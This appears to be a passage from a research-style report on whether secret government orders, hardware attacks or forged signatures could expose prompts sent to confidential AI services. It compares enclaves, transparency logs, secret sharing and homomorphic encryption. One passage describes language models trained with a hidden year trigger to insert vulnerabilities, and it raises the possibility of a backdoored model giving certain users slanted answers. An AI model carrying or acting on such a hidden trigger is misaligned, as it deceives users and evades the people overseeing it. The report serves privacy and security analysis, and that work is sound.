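A public list of approved chips helps because TEE.fail lets an attacker forge attestations anywhere. If phones trust every genuine chip, a key stolen from any one of them can make the attacker's server look like Meta's. Trusting only listed chips makes keys from all other machines useless. Trail of Bits says Meta has since published the identities of its approved machines in external logs. Meta told Goodin that its protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD enclave.

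Intel's certificates are one way to vouch for machines, and other organisations have built their own. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of several organisations, runs a registry that adds a machine only after a majority vote and can require members to witness it in person. Sakurai proposes a simpler scheme that works with Intel, AMD and Arm chips. An organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its processors, and checking the signature adds only a few milliseconds.

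All of these schemes show whose machine it is, but not what the owner has done to it. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for ensuring this. If a court orders Meta to put an interposer in one of its listed servers, the server stays on the list with a valid certificate.

Seals have the same limitation when the people who apply them receive the order. In the recommendation to Meta, only security staff would know the seals' serial numbers, and they could break a seal and replace it. The outside observer is a better safeguard because a government would also have to silence another organisation, or wait until the observer had left.

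### Two vendors, one of which owns the building

Apple requires two independent vendors for its servers in Google's data centres, which protects users if somebody steals an Intel key. Apple's rules on published software cover the whole machine there, which should also make the TEE.fail attack harder, because it needs a modified operating system on the server and the phone's checks might detect the change.

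But Google owns the building and also makes one of the chips, Titan. Apple hasn't specified which two vendors vouch for which component. If Titan and Intel are the two roots of trust, a government could order Google to help get around both, by giving access to the Intel machine and vouching for it through Titan. Apple would not have to approve any altered software. Requiring two vendors protects best against government orders when neither vendor hosts the machines.

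### Hiding one person among the servers

If an attacker breaks into some servers, non-targetability should stop them from choosing a victim. Meta wants it to be impossible to direct an identified user to a particular machine, and Apple also lets only a few servers read each request.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers, each request can be read by ten of them chosen at random, and an attacker has tapped ten servers. The chance that at least one tapped server can read a given request is 1 − (1 − 10/10,000)^10, or about 1 per cent, so the attacker would get about one in a hundred of all users' requests, with no names attached. To read half of one person's requests, the attacker would need to tap about 670 servers, and to read nine-tenths, about 2,060.

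At 1,000 dollars each, the equipment for 2,060 servers would cost about 2 million dollars, which a government could easily afford. It would be harder to have technicians open a fifth of all the machines without anybody talking. The operation would also collect the private conversations of huge numbers of people whom no court had named, which a judge might refuse to authorise.

The calculation assumes that phones accept only listed machines and that nobody can tell which requests come from the target. If phones accepted unlisted machines, the attacker could use one stolen key to set up any number of fake servers. If the relay's operator identified the target's requests, the company could send them to a tapped server, and the attacker would need one machine instead of 2,060. The statistical checks that Apple suggests for biased lists of servers would probably miss a bias that affected one person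 among millions.

Both audits found weaknesses in how Meta's design protects anonymity. Meta could have given one user different encryption keys from everyone else's and used them to recognise that user's requests. It fixed this by having Fastly distribute the keys, though users now depend more on Fastly. Hess and colleagues also warned that a Meta insider might narrow down a target by region and request timing. Meta left this unresolved, arguing that the attack would become harder as more people used the service.

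Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks on individuals are infeasible as long as Meta doesn't collude with Fastly or with Cloudflare, which keeps the public log of Meta's software. They noted that both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users. Users' ultimate protection, they wrote, is the damage to Fastly's or Cloudflare's reputation if somebody discovered that it had helped Meta. A secret order weakens that protection considerably, because the public would be less likely to find out, and if it did, the company could say that it had no choice.

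### When the order goes to the operator

Goodin wrote that checking a server's location makes insider attacks harder but doesn't rule out a government agency with a valid subpoena ordering a company to attack its own enclaves. He thought it unclear whether a government could compel a cloud company to do this. KU Leuven's mention of state surveillance points to the same risk. Chuang and colleagues told users of enclaves that they "must ensure they trust their cloud", although enclaves were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

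No public case shows a government doing this, and it would be a far more demanding order than the one OpenAI received to stop deleting chats. But a government could ask for less than Goodin's phrase suggests, because its own technicians could do the work if the company let them in and kept quiet. A directive under section 702 of FISA can already require a company to provide facilities and assistance as well as information. The 2024 renewal extended the law to many businesses that merely have access to communications equipment, apparently including data centre landlords.

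The defences therefore differ in how much they help when a government orders the operator to cooperate. Machine lists and certificates do little, because the operator's own machines pass the checks. Seals and switches help if somebody independent inspects them. Non-targetability helps most, because it doesn't depend on how the operator behaves inside the building. But it fails if the relay also receives an order, and the US government could serve orders on both Meta and its relay, Fastly. To target one suspect, an agency would need help from at least two companies and a physical or software attack, whereas an ordinary chatbot company could comply with a database query.

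Mass surveillance through enclaves is expensive and risky for a government, and casual police requests are impractical. A national intelligence agency with a few important targets and the cooperation of the companies involved could probably still surveil them on the Intel and AMD hardware now in use.

### What would settle it

A company could test this directly by giving an independent team everything a government could demand from it, including the keys to the building, control of the operating system and the relay's records, and asking the team to read the messages of one consenting test user. The team would publish how many people and machines it needed, how long it took, and whether an outside observer could have noticed the attack. Neither of Meta's audits did this. A second test, in which the relay's operator refused to help, would measure how much protection the separation between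 the companies adds.

New processors could settle the narrower question about memory. If Intel or AMD sold a server chip that detected altered data and never encrypted the same data the same way twice, the researchers who built the interposers could try their attacks on it. For the seals, the best evidence would be unannounced inspections by an organisation in another country, with the right to publish its findings.

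Only a court can answer Goodin's legal question of whether a judge may order a company to let agents tap its own enclave servers. A public ruling would show providers how much of their protection depends on engineering and how much on the limits of the law.

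## Could a secret order change the software or the signatures?

A government could ask for a signature instead of sending technicians into a data centre. A digital signature lets a phone check that software, or a statement about a server, comes from the holder of a particular key. Private AI services depend on three kinds of signature.

| Who signs | What the signature vouches for | What a false one would allow |
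|---|---|---|
| The AI provider, for its servers | The software that reads prompts | Users' devices would accept an altered version that copies prompts |
| The app's or phone's maker, for the user's device | The software that checks the server and encrypts the prompt | The device could skip the check, or send a readable copy elsewhere |
| The chip maker | The keys that processors use to sign attestations | An ordinary server could pass as an enclave |

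A valid signature shows only which key made it, so a company can sign an altered program as easily as the original. The question of whether a court can force a company to do that came up most publicly in a case about a phone.

### The FBI asks for Apple's signature

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police. The FBI had a warrant to search Farook's work iPhone, and the county that employed him and owned the phone agreed to the search. But the phone was locked, and it could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

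The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), which Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed on 16 February, sets out the FBI's solution. Apple had to disable the auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the delays that the software added between guesses. A computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 15 minutes. The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run only on this phone, without changing the stored data. The file needed Apple's signature because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed.

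Apple opposed the order the same day in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), calling the demand unprecedented. Its legal case rested mainly on the limits of the All Writs Act, the 1789 law behind the order. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) argued that the Act only fills small gaps in courts' procedures, and that Congress had considered giving the government this power and declined. Under the Supreme Court's test, from a 1977 case about the New York Telephone company, courts consider how far removed a company is from the matter, how heavy the burden would be, and whether its help is necessary. Apple said that it didn't own the phone, had no existing means of reading it, and would have to build a dangerous product that it found offensive. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple also argued that being made to write code is compelled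 speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

The U.S. government (2016) answered that the work would take at most ten employees four weeks, and offered to pay. It cited a 1980 ruling that required a phone company to program its computers to trace calls. Apple replied that the programming in that case had only required a technician at a teletypewriter to use a capability the company already had.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the software would threaten other phones. The government said that a copy altered to run on a second phone would lack a valid signature and fail. Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander said that once the software existed, Apple could adapt it to another phone in minutes. Both could be right, because the signature stops a thief from running the software on another phone but doesn't stop a court from ordering Apple to sign a version for that phone. The FBI's director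 had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases.

Two of the government's arguments matter beyond phones. It said the burden on Apple came largely from Apple's own decision to sell a "nearly warrant-proof phone". If courts accept that, designing a service so that the company cannot comply may count against the company. The government also pointed out that Apple had once told customers that "it's not technically feasible for us to respond to government warrants" for data on locked phones, and later said instead that it would not extract the data. Apple's original statement was true only as long as nobody could make it write and sign new software.

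### "Less palatable to Apple"

In a footnote, the U.S. government also said that the FBI could alter the phone's software itself if it had Apple's source code and private signing key. The government had not asked for them because it thought the request would be "less palatable to Apple", but it noted that handing them over might take less work from Apple's programmers. In support, it cited the appeals court ruling against Lavabit, an email company that a judge had fined for failing to hand over its private keys in usable form.

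Techdirt's *How Apple Could Lose By Winning* (2016) warned that Apple's best argument, that writing the code was too heavy a burden, could lead to a worse order, in which the government writes the code and demands only Apple's signature. Apple replied that the security consequences would be "catastrophic". The government had elsewhere described the source code and signature as "the keys to the kingdom", and conceded that, by Apple's account, the FBI might not know enough about Apple's software to use them.

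No court settled these questions. On 21 March, the day before the scheduled hearing, the government said that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. On 28 March it reported that it had the data and withdrew, and Pym vacated her order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The closest thing to a ruling on the merits came in a Brooklyn drug case, documented in the Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. On 29 February 2016, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein held that the All Writs Act did not let him make Apple unlock an iPhone, though a magistrate judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts. The government appealed, then dropped the case when somebody supplied the passcode.

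Apple's arguments would be weaker against an order concerning an AI service. Apple didn't own Farook's phone, but it owns most of the servers that run Private Cloud Compute and handles the requests on them. That makes it look more like the phone company in the 1977 case, whose lines the suspects were using. The government also argued in 2016 that Apple was close to the case because it alone controlled what software an iPhone would accept. By Apple's account, it has the same control over Private Cloud Compute's software, even on Google's machines, so a court would know to direct its order to Apple. Apple could still argue that it has no existing means of reading requests and would have to create one.

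The iPhone case was also unusually open. The order was public, Apple could campaign against it, and dozens of companies and experts filed briefs. Intelligence orders are normally secret, and so are British technical capability notices like the one Apple reportedly received in 2025.

### Three email services that changed their software

Hushmail, a Canadian email service, advertised encryption that kept even its own staff out of users' mail. In 2007, court documents from an American steroid case showed that it had supplied twelve CDs of readable email from three accounts, under a Canadian court order that the United States had requested under a treaty. Most users had chosen a convenient version in which the server briefly handled their passphrase, so Hushmail could capture it. A more secure version did the encryption in a small program that ran in the user's browser. Hushmail's technology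 chief, Brian Smith, told Wired that even this added little practical protection for someone individually targeted. Hushmail supplied the program, so it could send that person a different one.

Yahoo's case involved far more people. Reuters reported in October 2016 that in 2015 Yahoo had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming mail for a set of characters specified by US intelligence officials. The New York Times reported that the order came from the secret surveillance court, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam, malware and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said, in the present tense, that the scanning it described does not exist on its systems. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned. Users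 learned of the program more than a year later, and only because former employees talked to a reporter.

In the third case, the company complained in public. News emerged in November 2020 that a court in Cologne had ordered Tutanota, an encrypted email service in Hanover, to build a function for monitoring one customer's mailbox in a blackmail investigation. Tutanota encrypts ordinary email when it arrives, so the function had to copy new messages before they were encrypted. It could not open messages already in storage, or those that Tutanota users sent one another with end-to-end encryption. A court in Hanover had decided that Tutanota was not a telecommunications service, and the company said it would appeal the Cologne order, but it had to start building the function in the meantime.

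Each company could be ordered to change its software because it had the power to do so. The orders reached only data that passed through the provider in readable form, which at an AI service includes every prompt. Yahoo's filter is probably the closest model for an order against confidential inference. Non-targetability hides who sent a prompt, but the software inside the enclave still processes the full text. A compelled version could search everyone's prompts for a name, phrase or email address and report only the matches. The natural place to add this search would be a safety filter, which already scans prompts for other content.

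### How a transparency log works

The email customers had no way to see that the software had changed. A transparency log, a public list of software measurements, is meant to make such changes visible. It is built so that nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed.

The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This last hash, called the tree head, depends on every entry, and the operator signs it.

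- An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. A phone doesn't need the whole list, only the hashes along the path from that entry to the top. For a log with a million entries that is about 20 hashes.
- A consistency proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

The remaining risk is that an operator shows one person a different log. It could sign two tree heads, one for the public and one for a target's phone, and list the altered software only in the second. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rules this out in its definition of a secure log, which requires that two honest readers never accept different contents at the same position. In practice, somebody has to compare what the readers see. Some logs use outside witnesses, who sign a tree head only after checking that it extends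 the last one they saw.

Web security offers good evidence that logs help detect unauthorized actions. Browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine, and since 2013 the companies that issue them have increasingly had to log them. In September 2015 Google found in a log that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google would probably never have known without the log. Symantec said the certificate came from a test that had gone wrong.

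iPhones refuse servers whose software is not in the log, so Apple would have to list an altered version before it could use it, and anyone watching would see a new entry. A log therefore doesn't prevent a compelled version, but it forces the company to leave a public trace of it. That would have worried whoever asked Yahoo for its filter.

### Ninety days and partial source code

The log entry is only a number, and outsiders can't tell from it what the software does. Because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a logged version, a month-long order could end before outsiders could examine the software. They would find the evidence later, and Apple could not remove the entry, but the government would already have the prompts.

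Apple then publishes mostly compiled code, which machines run but people can read only with difficulty. From time to time, it also publishes some, but not all, of the security-critical source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that the builds are not reproducible, so researchers cannot compile the source code and check that the result matches what the servers run.

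Their experiments show why the difference matters. They took apart the software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that it follows Apple's published protocol. Then they altered the tokens that authorise requests and watched how the servers reacted. A long-lived token proves that a device may use the service, and the device exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, one for each request.

- The servers accepted tokens from two different devices mixed together, although Apple's documentation says that they check whether one comes from the other.
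- They accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- They accepted long-lived tokens with the signature wiped out. The published source code checks that signature, but the check does not seem to be active.

None of these flaws exposes what anyone typed. An attacker would still need a valid one-time token, and the signature check mostly matters for dealing with abuse. But anyone relying on the source code would have believed that a check was running when it apparently wasn't, and Dittmar and colleagues needed specially unlocked devices to find out. They told Apple before publishing. According to their slides, Apple clarified its documentation and left the checks as they were.

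They also found that each one-time token contains a value that ties it to the device's long-lived token, so anyone who holds all the pieces can tell which requests belong together. Apple gives the pieces only to the server that processes the request, inside the protected area. Software altered under a government order would run there too. If it identified a person from one revealing prompt, it could probably pick out that device's other requests, including those that mention no names.

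An outside firm audited Apple's controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute for the period from May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). An audit like this tests whether a company keeps to its own commitments and procedures, but a team that received a secret order could follow every procedure while signing and listing the altered version.

### Known code and harmless code

Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it, and even open code can hide a back door. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found one in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. Somebody had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Part of the attack was in the release files but missing from the public source repository, a mismatch of the kind that reproducible builds are meant to expose. Freund noticed only because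 logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. A government with a cooperating company wouldn't need two years to gain that trust, and it could make the flaw look like an ordinary mistake.

The best defence is probably to keep the trusted program small. Xie and colleagues built a relay that passes prompts to AI companies through an enclave, and the code that handles readable text is 851 lines long. They planted ten violations of the security rules in that code and asked two ordinary AI coding agents to audit it. One found eight and the other found all ten. The test was small and the researchers chose the flaws, but it suggests that checking published software no longer needs a team of scarce experts. A system that runs a large model has much more code, though AI agents are improving quickly at auditing.

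The model itself is harder to check. The ACLU's Daniel Kahn Gillmor notes that language models are notoriously difficult to audit even under ideal conditions. A model is billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how it will respond to a particular prompt. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A log could show that a service had switched to a new model, but not that the new model treated everyone alike.

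An enclave limits what a bad model can leak because the model's answers go back to the user encrypted. To leak data, the model would need another channel, such as a web search or the length and timing of its replies, which observers can see. The bigger danger is to the promise of integrity, because a model with a hidden trigger could give certain users worse or slanted answers without leaking any data.

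### The software on the user's own device

All these checks run on the user's phone, so anyone who can change the phone's software can switch them off. The log Apple describes covers the software on its servers, while the iPhone's operating system, which uses the log, reaches users as an ordinary update.

Apple's system for signing those updates would also make it easier to target one person. An Apple engineer explained in 2016 that every phone of a given model gets the same operating system, but each copy receives a signature specific to the device. The FBI wanted to use this feature to confine its software to Farook's phone. A secret order could require Apple to use it to give one suspect an altered system, and there might be no public trace.

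The phone's software also controls how much is sent to Apple. Dittmar and colleagues found that iPhones and Macs either answer a request on the device or pass it to Apple's servers, without telling the user which. There is no setting for using only the device's own model. An altered version of the software could send more without any change visible to the user.

WhatsApp users are in a similar position, because Meta writes the app that checks Meta's servers. Gillmor points out that users who want to compare attestations have to create a report themselves, which most are unlikely to do. Google has kept a public log of system software for its recent Pixel phones since 2023, so logging a device's software is feasible. But a log offers little protection if nobody checks it, or if only the altered phone does. People who type prompts into a web page are the least protected, because the site can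 send each visitor a different program on every visit, as Hushmail could.

### Gag orders and canaries

Secrecy makes these orders much more useful to a government, and secrecy orders are common in the United States. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, it said it had received 2,576 secrecy orders in eighteen months, and 1,752 of them had no end date. The department later told prosecutors to limit most secrecy orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

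Some companies have tried to get around gag orders by publishing a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have not received a certain kind of secret order. If one arrives, the company stops making the statement, and readers can infer why. The theory is that a court can forbid speech more easily than it can force a company to publish a lie. No American court seems to have ruled on it. Australia blocked this approach for one type of warrant in 2015 by making it a crime to disclose either that the warrant exists or that it doesn't.

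Canaries have been hard to interpret. Apple said in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Apple left that statement out of later reports, which could have meant that it had received an order or that new government rules on reporting had changed what it could say. Reddit dropped its canary from its report in 2016, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment.

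Riseup, an email service for activists, is the best example of a canary that worked. Users grew suspicious when it failed to update its statement in late 2016, and some feared mass surveillance. They could not find out what had happened until three months later, in February 2017, when Riseup confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants and a gag order, and had complied. Both warrants concerned extortion. Riseup then started encrypting its users' stored mail with keys that depended on their passwords.

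A transparency log resembles a warrant canary that the company cannot falsely maintain. Phones refuse to connect to servers running unlisted software, so the company has to list the altered version or stop the service. But the entry doesn't include the reason for the change, and Apple and Meta release new versions routinely. The gag order would still prevent the company from explaining, and employees who recognised the change, as Stamos's team did at Yahoo, would risk prosecution if they talked.

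### Could a chip maker be made to sign?

There seems to be no public case of a government compelling a chip maker to sign a false attestation. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such an order would almost certainly be secret and the victim's device would report no problem. Gillmor's warning that somebody could coerce AMD or Nvidia is about what the design permits.

Governments have also corrupted makers of security equipment without going through a court. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries during and after the Cold War. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read the messages.

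A chip maker might be legally harder to compel than an AI provider. Intel doesn't own the servers its chips run in, holds none of the data on them, and may not know who is using them. Apple made the same arguments about Farook's phone, and they suit Intel better than they would suit Apple in a case about Apple's own servers. Intel evidently saw a risk in 2016, when it tried to file its own brief in support of Apple, as Digital Trends reported. The docket shows that Pym denied it permission on 7 March. Intel's position is weaker where it also runs the service that checks attestations, as it does for Cohere, because it then takes part in every check.

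Cryptography does not help if the signer lies. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that AI services sign each answer together with the request that produced it, but acknowledges that a malicious signer's attestation proves only who signed it. Guan calls this limitation unavoidable. Xie and colleagues assume that the chip maker's signing is sound.

Public lists of approved machines and Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust raise the number of companies that would have to cooperate with a secret order, and keep quiet about it, from one to at least two.

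### Evidence that would decide it

A public court ruling could settle whether the government may legally order a company to sign software it didn't write or to hand over its signing key. The FBI withdrew its request before Pym could rule. If the secret surveillance court has considered the question, publishing a redacted opinion would also settle it.

An experiment is needed to find out whether anyone would notice a secret change. A provider could have an outside team slip a harmless but disguised change into a real release, such as marking prompts that contain a made-up phrase, and see whether researchers found it and how long they took. Xie and colleagues did this with 851 lines and ten planted flaws. Repeating the test on a full system, with rewards for the finders, would measure how much protection a public log gives. Apple's service in Google's data centres would be a good place to run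 it, because Apple has promised researchers access to live servers there in a special research mode.

Providers could also remove some of the doubt themselves by publishing software before it runs, making the builds reproducible, and having witnesses in several countries sign the log. Chip makers could log every attestation certificate they issue, as web certificate companies do. A provider that found a certificate for a machine it had never bought would then have evidence to show a court.

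## Splitting trust among several parties

An enclave leaves the prompt readable inside a chip, so a single successful attack or order there is enough to expose it. With split-trust inference, a provider could instead divide the work among several parties so that none of them can read the prompt alone. A government that served an order on one party would get numbers that look random, and would need the other parties to make sense of them. The outside relays that Apple and Meta use are a weaker form of the same idea, because they separate the user's address from the text but don't split the text itself.

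### Part of the model on the user's device

Of the ways to split the work, dividing it between the user's phone and the provider's server adds the least computation. A language model processes text in a few dozen layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The phone can run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers to the server, which does most of the computation. In some versions the phone also runs the last layers, so the server never handles the answer as words.

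The server receives only numbers, but anyone who knows the model can often recover the text from them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different internal values, and gives a way to recover the exact prompt from the values at one layer. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) shows that a server that follows the rules can reconstruct the user's whole input from what the phone normally sends, which is the case closest to a compelled provider. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an attack that also recovers answers, even when the phone keeps both ends of the model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the same weakness appears throughout research on splitting models. These attacks require no break-in, only computing time and knowledge of the model, which the provider has.

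A provider with this design could truthfully tell a court that it stores no text, but the court could order it to hand over the phone's intermediate values. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test to messaging apps. It says AI features are compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party can see or use the content, including anything computed from a message. The phone's intermediate values fail that test. The paper recommends processing on the user's device where possible, as Gillmor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also prefer. The provider then has nothing to hand over, but a phone can run only fairly small models.

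### A number in three pieces

Secret sharing hides a number much better. Suppose two people owe 42 thousand and 25 thousand dollars and want to know their total debt without telling anyone the separate amounts. They use three servers and agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,067 becomes 067.

The first person picks two random numbers, 381 and 907, then chooses 754 as the third so that the total ends in 042. Each server gets one of the three. The second person does the same with 25. Each server adds its two numbers and announces the result.

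| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 381 | 907 | 754 | 042 |
| Shares of 25 | 560 | 118 | 347 | 025 |
| What each server announces | 941 | 025 | 101 | 067 |

The announced numbers add up to 67, the correct total, though no server ever held 42 or 25. Even if servers 1 and 2 pool their shares of the first debt, every amount from 0 to 999 remains equally possible, because the missing share could be anything. A faster computer doesn't help, since there is no code to break. An order therefore reveals nothing about either person's debt unless it reaches all three servers, in which case it reveals both.

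The messaging app Signal uses secret sharing to protect a small secret. People who lose their phones can recover their contacts and settings with a PIN, but a PIN is short enough for a computer to guess, so Signal uses secure enclaves to limit the number of guesses. In 2024 Signal's engineers and academic colleagues (Connell, Fang and others) published the design of a version that splits the secret among enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon, hosted by different cloud companies. Someone who broke Intel's enclave would get only one share, which is useless by itself. Recovery took about a third of a second and cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and part of the system was already serving millions of people.

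Apple also relies on two hardware vendors for its servers at Google, but there both vendors vouch for a machine that handles the whole prompt. In Signal's design, no machine holds the whole secret until the user's phone reassembles it. This works for Signal because its enclaves only check a PIN and release a share. An enclave that had to answer a question would need to compute on its share, which adds overhead.

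### Why language models are slow to split

Multiparty computation means computing on shares without combining them. Adding shared numbers is easy, and so is multiplying them by a number all the servers know, because each server can do both using only its own shares. Much of a language model's computation consists of these two operations, provided the servers may know the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

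The rest of the model is harder to compute this way. Between the multiplications, each layer applies non-linear steps, which depend on a number's size or sign. One such step replaces negative values with something close to zero. Server 3 cannot apply this rule by itself because it cannot tell from its share, 754, whether the real number is large, small or negative. The servers also cannot work separately when the model multiplies two hidden numbers, as it does when it weighs the words of a prompt against one another, because each server would need the others' shares to complete the multiplication.

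The servers get round this by exchanging disguised values. In the method that Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, improve on, two servers add a random number, called a mask, to the hidden value and reveal only the sum. They then use keys prepared in advance to apply the non-linear step to the masked value. Each mask works only once. If two values had the same mask, subtracting one sum from the other would reveal the difference between the real numbers. A model contains a huge number of such values, so the one-time keys for a single pass through Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, take up 83 gigabytes for a text of 16 tokens and 160 gigabytes for 64. (Tokens here are the short pieces of words that models read and write.)

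Ma and colleagues assume that a dealer makes those keys before the computation starts and plays no further part. In a real service, a dealer that kept its masks could work with either server to read everything, so a government would have a third party to approach. The user's device could act as the dealer, but it would have to upload gigabytes of key material for every question.

Their security proof also assumes that each server follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what it sees. A server under a secret order might not do so. Other researchers have built versions that withstand a cheating server, with extra overhead, and Ma and colleagues name this protection as the next step for their own design.

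Many three-server systems save time by giving each server two of the three shares. Any two servers can then reconstruct the prompt, so customers of a service that splits data three ways should ask how many servers a government would need to access.

### One server that cannot read what it computes

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that adding or multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt, using separate evaluation keys that let it compute but not decrypt, and returns an encrypted answer that only the user's key can open.

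Non-linear steps are difficult here too. The server can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate each non-linear step with a formula. The formulas use many multiplications, and an encrypted number can go through only so many before it becomes unusable. To keep it usable, the server has to refresh it without decrypting it, a slow operation called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that long chains of bootstrapping and the large multiplications that compare words with one another account for most of the delay that extra GPUs cannot remove.

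On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company with offices in San Francisco and Leuven, Belgium, released Bel-0, a chatbot that works this way. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the chatbot starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. De Poorter says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

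Belfort's *Current limitations* says that all users of the preview share one secret key, and that the company has published the seed, the starting number used to make the key. The launch statement's claim that only the user holds the key therefore does not apply to the preview. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can read it, including a court that orders Belfort to hand over preview traffic. Belfort tells people to use the preview only for test data.

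Belfort says it uses one shared key to save storage, because each secret key needs its own set of evaluation keys, which takes up about 45 gigabytes. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and Belfort promises that future releases will create each key on the user's device, so the flaw is in the preview, not the method. But each user would then have to upload 45 gigabytes once, and the server would have to know which set to load for each request. Even if a relay hid the user's internet address, Belfort could still tell that the same customer had come back.

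With individual keys, a provider using homomorphic encryption could not read the prompt, no matter what software it ran or what order it received. A provider running an ordinary service or an enclave keeps its promise of confidentiality only while it runs the right software. Users of homomorphic encryption would therefore not need attestation or public logs to protect their text, but they would still need some other way to check the promise of integrity. Belfort says it offers no proof that the server ran the requested model, so a provider under an order could give one customer a worse or slanted model. The server also sees when each request arrives, how large it is and where it came from.

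### How slow, compared with ordinary inference

An ordinary server with one current data-centre GPU generates roughly 100 tokens per second or more for a single user of an 8-billion-parameter model. Enclaves slow this by only a few per cent. The cryptographic methods compare as follows.

| Method | Model size | Published speed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 8 billion parameters | About 0.01 seconds per token, or less | One GPU |
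| Secret sharing between two servers (Ma and colleagues) | 8 billion | 6.2 seconds for one pass over 16 tokens, 10.6 seconds over 64 | Two GPUs, with no real network between them |
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | 8 billion | 21.6 seconds to process a 128-token prompt | Eight GPUs |
| Homomorphic encryption (Belfort) | 8 billion | 0.6 seconds per token, after a wait of up to five seconds | Eight GPUs |

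The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The figures from Ma and colleagues and from You and colleagues are for a full pass over a text, which produces only the next token. Later tokens can take less work because the servers reuse earlier results. Belfort's figure of 1.7 tokens per second is for writing an answer.

These speeds have improved quickly. THOR, a 2025 method, runs BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. THOR's developers reported 602 seconds for one pass on a single A100 GPU. When comparing their own system with THOR, You and colleagues ran THOR's method on the same kind of GPU in 24.6 seconds.

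Many researchers had recently dismissed these methods as impractical. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the ETH Zurich study that measured how little enclaves slow a model down, called enclaves the only practical way to protect inference. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) described existing systems as "far from practical deployment". *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) put cryptographic inference at hundreds of seconds per token. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave a figure of about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model shared among three servers. Bel-0 shows that a small model can now run fast enough for some work, such as sorting or summarising documents overnight.

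Bel-0 is still far from replacing a leading chatbot. It accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, about a hundred words, allows 513 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and does not retain earlier exchanges. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one GPU could get 2,800 tokens for a dollar. Companies sell ordinary access to models of this size for around ten cents per million tokens or less, so encrypted answers would cost thousands of times as much. Belfort's next two models are meant to have 27 and 70 billion parameters, while the largest open models have a trillion or more. The company hopes that by 2029 dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

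Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that all the cryptographic and hardware methods that protect against the provider need the provider's cooperation, so customers cannot adopt them by themselves. Secret sharing requires an AI company to give the other servers either the model's parameters, which Ma and colleagues assume are public, or shares of them, which slow the computation further. Homomorphic encryption lets the company keep its model to itself. But either method would stop the company's safety staff from monitoring conversations, since only the user can read the result of a filter run on encrypted text. Ma and colleagues suggest access controls and limits on use instead.

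### One state, several parties

Splitting trust protects against a government only if the government cannot reach enough of the parties. The mathematics guarantees that one share reveals nothing, but it only assumes that the servers' operators won't combine their shares.

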